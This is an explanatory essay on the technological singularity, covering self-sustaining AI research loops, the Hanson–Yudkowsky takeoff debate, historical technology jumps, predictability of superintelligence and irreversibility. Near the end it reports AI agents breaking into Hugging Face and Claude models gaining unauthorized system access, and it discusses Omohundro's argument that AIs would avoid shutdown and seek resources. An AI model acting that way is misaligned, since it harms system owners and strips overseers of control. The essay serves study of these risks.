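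They call this a very rough calculation, and the result depends heavily on the inputs. Published estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about threefold, for the first stage of training alone, to tenfold, for the whole process. With a tenfold gain, the threshold falls from 15 to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining if the staff's reports were accurate. But those reports are very likely exaggerated, and labour is only part of what research needs. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster as laboratories run more AI agents, which would lower the estimated return and raise the threshold.

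So the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the evidence cannot rule out that it is. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each extra point is increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. The main estimate is that each gain in software efficiency leads to a further gain about 0.56 times as large, so the gains add up to about 2.3 times the first one. If the factor were 0.9, they would add up to ten times the first one. Progress would therefore speed up noticeably as the loop approached the threshold, and it need not jump when the loop crossed it.

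### What could stop the loop?

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief, because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Suppose two parts each account for half the cost of training a model. Making one of them ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45 per cent, and making it a thousand times cheaper cuts the total by just under 50 per cent. Progress then stops until something improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can at most become twice as fast on that chip.

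Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but that is weak evidence of how it will do higher up. Impressive early results could therefore make the loop of AI improving AI seem stronger than it is.

The computing power needed for experiments may be a more serious limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Even a million AI systems doing research would have to share the available chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Some improvements to algorithms also help mainly in very large models, so their benefits might not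 appear until companies built more data centres.

Some research also has to happen in order. A thousand researchers cannot finish a thousand experiments in a day if each depends on the result of the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Phil Trammell's July 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

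More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data and could loosen some of these limits. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their theory but not in the 15 per cent threshold, because they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly. They also report a forecasting study from August 2025, in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that by 2029 effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast as before. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent.

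### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a more extreme possibility on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project might build an AI that improved itself from modest ability to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours, before the rest of the world could catch up. His view combined two independent claims, that the takeoff would be sudden and that it would be local.

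Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. While each fission caused less than one further fission on average, the reaction died away. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction doubled about every two minutes. The example shows how gradual growth can cross a threshold and change a system's behaviour in kind. It illustrates surprise less well, because the team could measure the reaction getting stronger as they added layers, and Fermi had predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining.

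His other main example, like Vinge's, was the rise of humans. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees, so a modest change to a mind may sometimes have enormous effects. AI Impacts lists this among the main arguments for expecting a jump near human-level AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model useful and so should find most of the intermediate steps.

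Hanson, an economist, replied that growth comes from a huge number of small innovations, which spread through trade, imitation and people changing jobs. He argued that the world economy has always improved the tools it uses to improve itself, yet no workshop or company has ever outgrown all the others combined. Farming and industry transformed the world without one farm or factory taking it over. He therefore found a rapid global acceleration much more believable than a local one. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep its improvements secret, and that an AI could use them at once without training people or trading with anyone.

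In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. He took this as evidence that a simple general method can overtake years of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson did not think success at one narrow game showed much about broader abilities.

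Language models have since given some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The models depend on vast amounts of human writing and expensive computing, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, as Hanson would expect. But one general kind of model can write, program and do mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than one of many specialized tools. Neither observation shows what would happen if a model could run its own research programme. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the acceleration became self-sustaining, a small technical lead could turn into a very large one.

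### How often has technology jumped before?

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to see how surprising one would be in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it finished expanding in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

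They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large and robust jump. Ten events caused all of these:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC;
- the giant steamship *Great Eastern*;
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables;
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight;
- the George Washington Bridge;
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War;
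- nuclear weapons;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile;
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 2 per cent over twenty years. But large robust jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the trends. The 14 per cent figure is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level by a jump, assuming it gets there at all.

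Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes the selection as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. But the researchers may have missed some jumps, since they studied certain trends for only short periods.

The two AI trends in the sample, image recognition and chess, were smooth in that neither AlexNet nor any chess program was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. This offers limited reassurance, because a jump measured in years is much harder to achieve when progress is fast. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by about 1,000 and a hundred-year jump by about 10^30. A five-year jump would multiply it by 32 and could be extremely disruptive, but the study would not count it.

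Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, noticed that fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a sudden advance may be a sign that faster progress will follow, which matters more for the singularity than the number of jumps.

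Some jumps were also predictable. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Grace suggests that someone watching trends in rocket speed and range could have foreseen the jump that the first intercontinental missile caused in 1957.

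### Jumps in capability and jumps in effects

A large technical jump need not change society much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners ran it at a loss and never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. But nuclear weapons were an abrupt advance in explosives, and they changed world politics just as abruptly.

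AI could produce a similar mismatch. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are necessary for the loop. AI might therefore advance very quickly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much more slowly in messier work. This is Chalmers's worry that abilities may not rise together. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

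In 2018, Christiano proposed defining takeoff by its effect on the economy. In a slow takeoff, as AI Impacts quotes him, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and over a complete eight-year interval before the first two-year one. He expects a slow takeoff because very powerful AI should exist for some years before incredibly powerful AI does, and should already be speeding up growth. Growth would still be fast, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, several times the present rate.

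Critics object that steady progress in AI could fail this test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a case in which AI is a tiny part of the economy but grows much faster than the rest, so it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates. A reply to the same post on LessWrong calculates how fast AI would have to grow for this to happen. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, people's output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

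| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in people's own output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles in one year. Tripling AI output each year is therefore close to the dividing line between a slow and a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, and much faster growth would make the takeoff fast. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Revenue is only a loose guide to what AI produces, but at that growth rate a slow takeoff does not look certain.

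Yudkowsky rejects the test more fundamentally. He told Christiano in 2021 that he expected ordinary economic growth to continue until AI suddenly kills everyone, so growth figures would give no warning. Growth could also stay low after a large jump in capability if laws or cautious firms kept a powerful AI out of most workplaces. Political resistance can also slow the technology itself. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

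A takeoff without any jump could still overwhelm institutions. Suppose world output doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two and then in one. This meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, and the growth rate could rise smoothly throughout. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law took more than three years to come into force. If the EU proposed a similar law at the start of the two-year doubling and it came into force three years later, the world economy would have quadrupled in the meantime.

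## Does greater-than-human intelligence make the future unpredictable?

Whether the takeoff is fast or slow, it would leave more and more decisions to minds that outthink people. Vinge concluded that people today cannot foresee what would follow. In 1993 Vinge relied mainly on comparisons between humans and animals, but there is a more general argument behind them:

1. People predict one another by modelling. To guess a rival's next step, you imagine her situation and work out what you would do in it.
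2. The model is only as good as the reasoning you put into it.
3. You cannot reproduce the reasoning of a mind that outthinks you, because if you could, you would be just as intelligent.
4. So once such minds decide what happens, you cannot predict what happens.

Novelists know a version of this argument, which holds that authors cannot write characters cleverer than themselves. Early in his career, Vinge proposed a story about a man with greatly amplified intelligence. He later recalled that the editor John W. Campbell told him that no one, including Vinge, could write it.

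Yet authors do write characters who are smarter than they are. Arthur Conan Doyle could spend a week on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes in a second, and he could decide who the murderer was before he invented the clues. But a novelist who writes about a scientist curing cancer can describe the celebrations, not the cure. She can portray what a superior mind achieves without knowing how it does so. This distinction is missing from the fourth step of the argument.

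### What a weak chess player can predict

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* examines the difference between predicting a chess player's moves and predicting the outcome of the game. Yudkowsky cannot predict Garry Kasparov's moves. If a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", sat in Kasparov's chair, Yudkowsky would guess the same moves for both men, because all he can do is look for the best move himself. But because he believes that Kasparov is the stronger player, he expects the game to end in a position that Kasparov has won.

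Chess ratings put numbers on this belief. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated d points above her opponent can expect an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Kasparov's peak rating was 2851. With that rating, he could expect to score about 0.88 points a game against a grandmaster rated 2500, and more than 0.999 against a club player rated 1500. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess can calculate these scores.

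A weak chess player who cannot predict Kasparov's moves may still assign accurate probabilities to them. In a comment on *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky's companion essay, a reader proposes a way to test this. If the player gave the actual move probability p, his surprise is −log p. The reader subtracts the average surprise that the player's own probabilities imply. If those probabilities are accurate, the differences average out to zero over many moves.

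A weak player could pass this test. But suppose a machine picked its moves at random, using the probabilities he assigns to Kasparov's. He would predict the machine exactly as well as he predicts Kasparov, yet the machine would lose nearly every game against a grandmaster. His probabilities for single moves therefore leave out his knowledge that Kasparov's moves will work.

To use that knowledge, he needs to know what Kasparov is trying to do. In ordinary chess, the rules tell him. But in a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all her pieces. A champion's moves would be just as baffling in either game, but she would aim for opposite results, and a spectator who did not know which game she was playing could not predict how it would end. So under Yudkowsky's distinction, the problem is knowing the mind's goals rather than matching its intelligence.

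In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. The chicken was right to expect food every day until the last. This example may be the best case for Vinge's view, because a regularity that depends on a more intelligent being's plans can end without warning. But a chicken that knew why people keep chickens would have expected to be killed, even if it understood nothing else about farming.

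The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both help achieve almost any goal. If he is right, people could predict roughly what a superintelligence would do first without knowing its final goals.

Outcomes are also hard to predict when the players are evenly matched. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played 48 games for the world championship in 1984 and 1985 and drew 40 of them, and the organizers stopped the match after five months without a winner. If several superintelligences of similar ability competed, an observer who knew what each one wanted still couldn't predict which would succeed. Even a spectator who is sure Kasparov will win can't say which pawns will survive. People who wonder what would happen to them after the transition may care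 most about details of this kind.

### Who denied the horizon in 1998?

Hanson organized a debate on Vinge's concept and invited 34 people to comment. Vinge noticed that the thirteen who replied objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He was used to hearing a different objection, that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

Hanson disputed Vinge's comparison of the gap between superhumans and people to the gap between people and goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have a general ability to use language and reason about abstract things, and they already have sciences of the mind, so they should be able to grasp the general nature of many minds more capable than their own. Groups of people also understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. Hanson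 therefore expected the future to hold the usual "fog of possibilities" rather than be impossible to foresee.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared minds to computers. A new computer is faster than an old one and has more memory, but in principle both can run the same programs, whereas a wristwatch cannot. He thought human minds were already like the old computer rather than the wristwatch, so a broad-minded person could understand anything a superhuman did, "given time and data".

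The condition about time weakens this reply. If a machine does a billion steps of a calculation in one second, a person checking one step per second would need about 32 years to follow it. She might understand every step, but too late to forecast anything. Hanson and Sullivan give good reasons to think that people could understand superhuman minds, but this doesn't mean people could predict what those minds would do.

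Bostrom distinguished three claims in Vinge: that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arise, and that the result would be unpredictable. He accepted that the first two might be true but doubted the third. He pointed out that it is a very strong claim, because it means that nothing can be known about the later world. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since no action would have foreseeable effects.

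Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, one could use economic reasoning to predict part of their behaviour. Above all, he argued that because people will create the first superintelligence, it will have its creators' values unless they make a serious mistake, and it will be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit those values. One could therefore predict the broad outcome by asking which values influential people are likely to hold at the time. He called this the track hypothesis, because each set of values would lead the world along its own track to its own end state.

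Bostrom admitted that someone could know what a superintelligence was aiming for and still be unable to picture the result. If it set out to maximize pleasure, people might not be able to work out what physical arrangement would do that, or imagine how it would feel. The exception for mistakes is a bigger weakness. If it turns out to be difficult to give a superintelligence the values its makers intend, a mistake may be the most likely outcome, and the prediction would then not be very informative. Bostrom made that difficulty a main theme of *Superintelligence* sixteen years later.

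The physicist Michael Nielsen thought people were treating prediction as all or nothing. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving him a very high probability of winning. A forecast is useful if it shows that some futures are more likely than others, or rules some out.

Nielsen gave physical and mathematical limits as examples. Special relativity makes it very unlikely that anything could send a signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have shown that certain problems have no efficient solution, however clever the solver. So people can identify limits on a superintelligence without being able to predict its actions. Nielsen was much less sure that anybody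 could foresee its politics or economics, but he noted that people are already bad at predicting politics and economics.

Vinge agreed that Nielsen had found clear counterexamples to his earlier suggestion that after the singularity every goal that people could state and measure would be attainable. He also admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, and the mind's advantage would come from vast unconscious processing, which would give it extraordinarily good intuition. People might understand its aims quite well but be baffled by its conclusions, roughly as a weak chess player knows that Kasparov is trying to win but is baffled by his moves.

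Others in the debate denied the horizon less directly. The philosopher Max More mainly doubted the speed of the change. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. If he was right, many familiar patterns would last for years after the first superintelligence appeared. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, wrote about how new techniques spread through trade and learning, and thought it unlikely that a single technology would give its first owners unlimited power. In a passage that Damien Broderick quoted, Sandberg also complained that people use unpredictability to end a discussion, much as religious believers appeal to the will of God.

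The novelist David Brin thought some kind of singularity was highly likely, because the only alternatives he saw were self-destruction and a retreat into traditional society. He did not argue against an event horizon and was open-minded about what kind of successors people might have, but he was certain that the future would not resemble *Blade Runner*, because a world with massive technology and little accountability could not sustain itself. At the time, Yudkowsky came closest to the strong claim. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

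On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney tested the comparison with animals. Insects do not understand people, but they have a simple model of the world that includes people. A butterfly treats a human as a large animal to avoid, and the model works because some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have done very well alongside people. Finney inferred that humans might predict some aspects of superhuman behaviour, at a level of detail they can handle, without coming close to understanding it. His examples are a little selective, because many insects have died out when people drained marshes.

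### Ordinary economics after the transition

Hanson later made detailed predictions in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that the first machines as capable as humans are emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains, accurate enough to do the same work. He draws most of his conclusions from supply and demand.

Suppose a good programmer earns $50 an hour, and an em who can do the same job costs $2 an hour to run. Anyone can profit by making another copy and renting it out for less than $50, so people keep making copies until the wage falls close to $2. The em population then grows about as fast as factories can build computers. Humans who have only their labour to sell can't compete, but those who own shares or land may become rich because the economy is growing so fast. Hanson guessed that it might double every month or so.

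He predicted where ems would live in the same way. To a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, a delay of a tenth of a second feels like 100 seconds. Ems who work together would want to avoid such delays, so they would crowd into a few very dense cities.

These forecasts could easily be wrong. Governments might restrict copying, or engineers might build other kinds of AI first, as they seem to be doing. Ems are also an easy case for prediction because they are human minds that run faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity. Supply and demand would be much less useful for predicting a world run by one superintelligence that traded with nobody. But each forecast follows from stated assumptions, and a reader can see which assumption would have to fail for it to be wrong. The forecasts therefore show that people can reason about the world after at least some kinds of transition.

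In the 1998 debate, Hanson also argued that Vinge disagreed with everyone else mostly about timing. Most thoughtful people, he suggested, would agree that the world a billion years from now is very hard to imagine if technology keeps improving. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman minds. If Hanson is right, the claim that the future is unpredictable depends largely on the claim that change will be sudden, and evidence for a slower takeoff weakens both.

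### Three schools

Yudkowsky was annoyed that people were mixing up different ideas about the singularity. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he separated three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
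| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict such a mind without being at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and progress surges to superintelligence |

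Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone might, for example, extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Nobody can make those predictions if the future after such AI is absolutely unpredictable, and they will be far too low if there is an intelligence explosion, because machines will by then be doing the research at machine speed. Absolute unpredictability also conflicts with an intelligence explosion, since "progress will surge to superintelligence" is a prediction about what smarter-than-human minds will do.

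The claims conflict less if they apply to different periods. Vinge's are consistent, because he used the hardware curve to estimate when superhuman minds would arrive and said that foresight would fail after that. Kurzweil's are harder to reconcile, because his forecasts continue to 2045, long after he expects machines to match people.

Yudkowsky also used chess to illustrate the event-horizon school's view. He said you must play as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, to know where it would move. This is nearly true (you could also run a copy of the program), but it does not imply absolute unpredictability. Deep Blue's designers could not have beaten it, yet they had good reason to expect it to play well because they had built it to search for strong positions.

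### Can the future be unknowable and the human era be over?

Vinge claimed in his 1993 paper that what lies beyond the singularity is unknowable and that it will not be a human era. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, because predicting that humans will not be in charge requires knowing something about that era.

If the old models fail at the singularity, their predictions lose their support, but they may still be true. Similarly, when a broken thermometer reads 20 degrees, the temperature may still be 20 degrees. If every model of human affairs fails, there is no support for forecasting either that human affairs will continue or that they will end.

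Both claims can be true if the end of the human era is defined as the day when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings on Earth. But that definition leaves open whether people will then be dead, well looked after or in control. Vinge clearly meant something more frightening, because he discussed the physical extinction of the human race.

A better reading is that the broad outcome is foreseeable and the details are not. This fits the chess example, the modest version of Vinge's claim, and his view that people should choose the initial conditions carefully. But it means the singularity is not an opaque wall. If somebody can predict that humans will lose control, other people can argue about whether he is right. *Vernor Vinge*, Brand's summary of a later talk, still uses the stronger word "unknowable" for the far side of the singularity.

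### Popper and the pinball

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper gave a well-known reason to doubt long-range forecasts that has nothing to do with superhuman minds. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. He thought the same limit applied to a calculating machine predicting its own future results.

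A forecaster in 1930 could not have foreseen the nuclear arms race, for instance, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938. But Popper did not think that his argument ruled out every social prediction, and people can sometimes predict a discovery without making it, just as they can sometimes predict the result of a chess game without knowing the moves. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described several undiscovered elements, and a chemist found the first of them, gallium, four years later. Moore's law predicted better chips for decades without specifying the inventions that made them possible.

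The other reason is chaos, in which tiny errors grow until they make the forecast useless. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball that bounces between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about 5, so after 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times. An uncertainty that started at the size of an atom is now a couple of centimetres, as wide as a disk, and nobody can predict which way the ball will go next. Measuring the starting position a thousand times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

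Errors in predicting a chaotic system grow so fast that even a superintelligence could not forecast it very far ahead. But a superintelligence could sometimes control such a system. Nobody can forecast the temperature outside an office two months from now to within a degree, but the temperature inside will be about 21 degrees if the heating works. A powerful mind with known goals might make parts of the future more predictable, just as Kasparov's presence in a chess game makes the winner easier to predict.

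Both of these limits already apply without superintelligence. New discoveries have always upset forecasts, and the weather was chaotic long before there were computers. Under both limits, predictions get worse gradually rather than failing at a sharp boundary. The pinball's position is almost certain after three bounces, doubtful after eleven and hopeless to predict after thirteen, though the ball will still end up at the bottom of the machine. Forecasts of future knowledge also become less reliable by degrees, because each discovery makes possible others that nobody had considered.

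Superintelligence could make forecasts become unreliable sooner. Suppose a forecast stays useful until a certain number of important discoveries have made it obsolete, and that this now takes twenty years. If discoveries came ten times as fast, the forecast would last two years. Someone used to planning decades ahead might well feel that the future had become unpredictable, but she would still know more about next month than about next year.

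## Would the transition be irreversible?

Poor foresight matters less if people can reverse a change that goes badly. Definitions of the singularity used to rule this out. In 2024 a typical encyclopedia entry still described growth that becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. By 2026 the usual wording kept the loss of control and the unpredictable consequences but dropped irreversibility.

Calling the transition irreversible can mean that people could not prevent the development of superintelligence, that they could not halt the transition once it was under way, or that they could not undo its results. An argument for one of these claims is not an argument for the others, since one can be true when another is false. For example, nobody can prevent winter, but it ends. A demolition crew can call off the job until the charges fire, but it cannot restore the building afterwards.

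### Could people stop it beforehand?

Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to build an advanced AI. If neither does, nothing changes. If only one does, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both do, each loses 5 because of the danger. Building is the better choice whatever the other country does, because a country that builds gains 10 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build, and loses 5 instead of 10 if the other does. Both countries therefore build, although both would prefer that neither had.

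This reasoning assumes that one country can win the race. If, as Vinge thought, nobody could confine a superhuman machine or use it as a tool, both countries would lose heavily as soon as either built one, and neither would gain by going first. A government that believed all of Vinge's paper would have no reason to race. He could reply that governments might not believe it, or that each small advance is beneficial until one turns out to be fatal. Disaster could plausibly happen this way, but only if people misjudge the danger, which they may not do.

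Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, denies that technology creates itself or develops autonomously. He also thinks a society organized around the idea of autonomous technology in effect denies people influence and dignity. Vinge could accept that people make every decision, because his argument is about what they will choose when they compete. Lanier's objection is stronger against writers who treat the singularity as the next step required by a law of history.

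According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, the historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to a door that people choose whether to open and then whether to walk through. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people should "close the gates" to superintelligence and to AI that matches humans in every area, and build other kinds of AI instead.

People have sometimes turned down or given up powerful technologies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Many countries forbid making heritable changes to human embryos, and when He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done so, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Airlines stopped supersonic passenger flights in 2003 because they cost too much. But the Soviet Union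 signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme, much as Vinge would have predicted.

These cases refute the idea that people always pursue a technology that offers an advantage. They are weaker evidence about AI, which has commercial uses in almost every industry. A ban on advanced AI would have one practical advantage, because training the largest models takes huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. But the ban would have to keep working, and if it had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of failing within a century. Such a ban would still last for decades on average.

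### Could people halt it once it is under way?

In the summer of 2026, the two leading AI companies each stopped some of their work. OpenAI did so after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

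OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved how it isolated and monitored its systems. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over concerns about cyber capabilities.

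Anthropic had similar trouble. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and another in which a model took unauthorized actions on the internet during a British government test. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

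So companies in fierce competition can stop valuable work without a law forcing them to. But these pauses were short and partial, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. Both companies used the time to make further training safer. Neither pause tested whether a company would stay paused for a year while a competitor overtook it.

Anthropic had doubts about that even before the incidents. It had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. Axios quotes the company's concern about what happens if one developer pauses to put safety measures in place, which is Vinge's competition argument applied to a single company. Anthropic now supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing" AI development. Coordination would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone, and verification would let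 each company check that the others had paused. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence than the pauses themselves, because signing it does not stop a training run.

The companies also stopped ordinary training, which their staff controlled. It might be much harder to halt an AI that did most of its own research and had goals it could not achieve if switched off. People would first have to notice that something was wrong, and a fast takeoff would give them less time to do so. Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.

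### Could people undo the results?

Human extinction is the clearest irreversible result, because nobody would be left to reverse it. But being permanent does not make extinction likely, and a transition to superintelligence need not cause it.

Survivors could also lose control permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts living people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. The analysis scores influence from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only the moment of assessment and does not show that the loss is permanent. Estonians, for example, had very little say in how their country was governed under Soviet rule, but they regained independence in 1991.

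A less drastic mechanism is path dependence, in which earlier choices limit later ones. It often comes from increasing returns, where something becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose two incompatible computer systems, A and B, cost the same. Half of all buyers think A is worth 10 points more, and the other half think B is. Each person who already uses a system adds one point to its value for every buyer.

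Buyers arrive in random order to choose between two equally good systems, A and B, and at first they all choose their favourite. But once B happens to be 11 users ahead, even people who prefer A do better with B, so every later buyer chooses it. On average, one system gains an 11-user lead after 121 purchases, and chance decides which one.

Now suppose that B has 1,000 users and A has 55, and that A improves until everybody thinks it is worth 200 points more than B. A person who switches alone gains 200 points but loses about 945 because so few others use A. So nobody switches, even though each of B's users would gain 200 points and lose nothing if they all switched together.

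Railways are a standard example. Britain settled a dispute over the distance between the rails with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and Jedlička largely credits the Union's victory for the standard that replaced them. But people can undo such choices if they act together. In 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail three inches inwards on about 11,500 miles of track in roughly two days. Sweden's switch to driving on the right worked in much the same way.

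AI could create similar dependence. Jedlička suggests that early choices about training data, safety rules and who controls the models may leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. That would happen only if developers kept building on the earlier models, and even then they could pay to start again. Path dependence makes going back expensive, but it would be impossible only if something also stopped people from coordinating or destroyed what they would go back to.

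### Lock-in by machines that do not age

Lock-in is a state of affairs that sustains itself so strongly that later generations can hardly change it. Lock-in has been difficult for human institutions to achieve because rulers die and their successors want different things. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for more than 35 years and arranged his own succession, but Spain adopted a democratic constitution three years after his death.

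In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel then wrote a fuller argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that pursued them for millions or even trillions of years.

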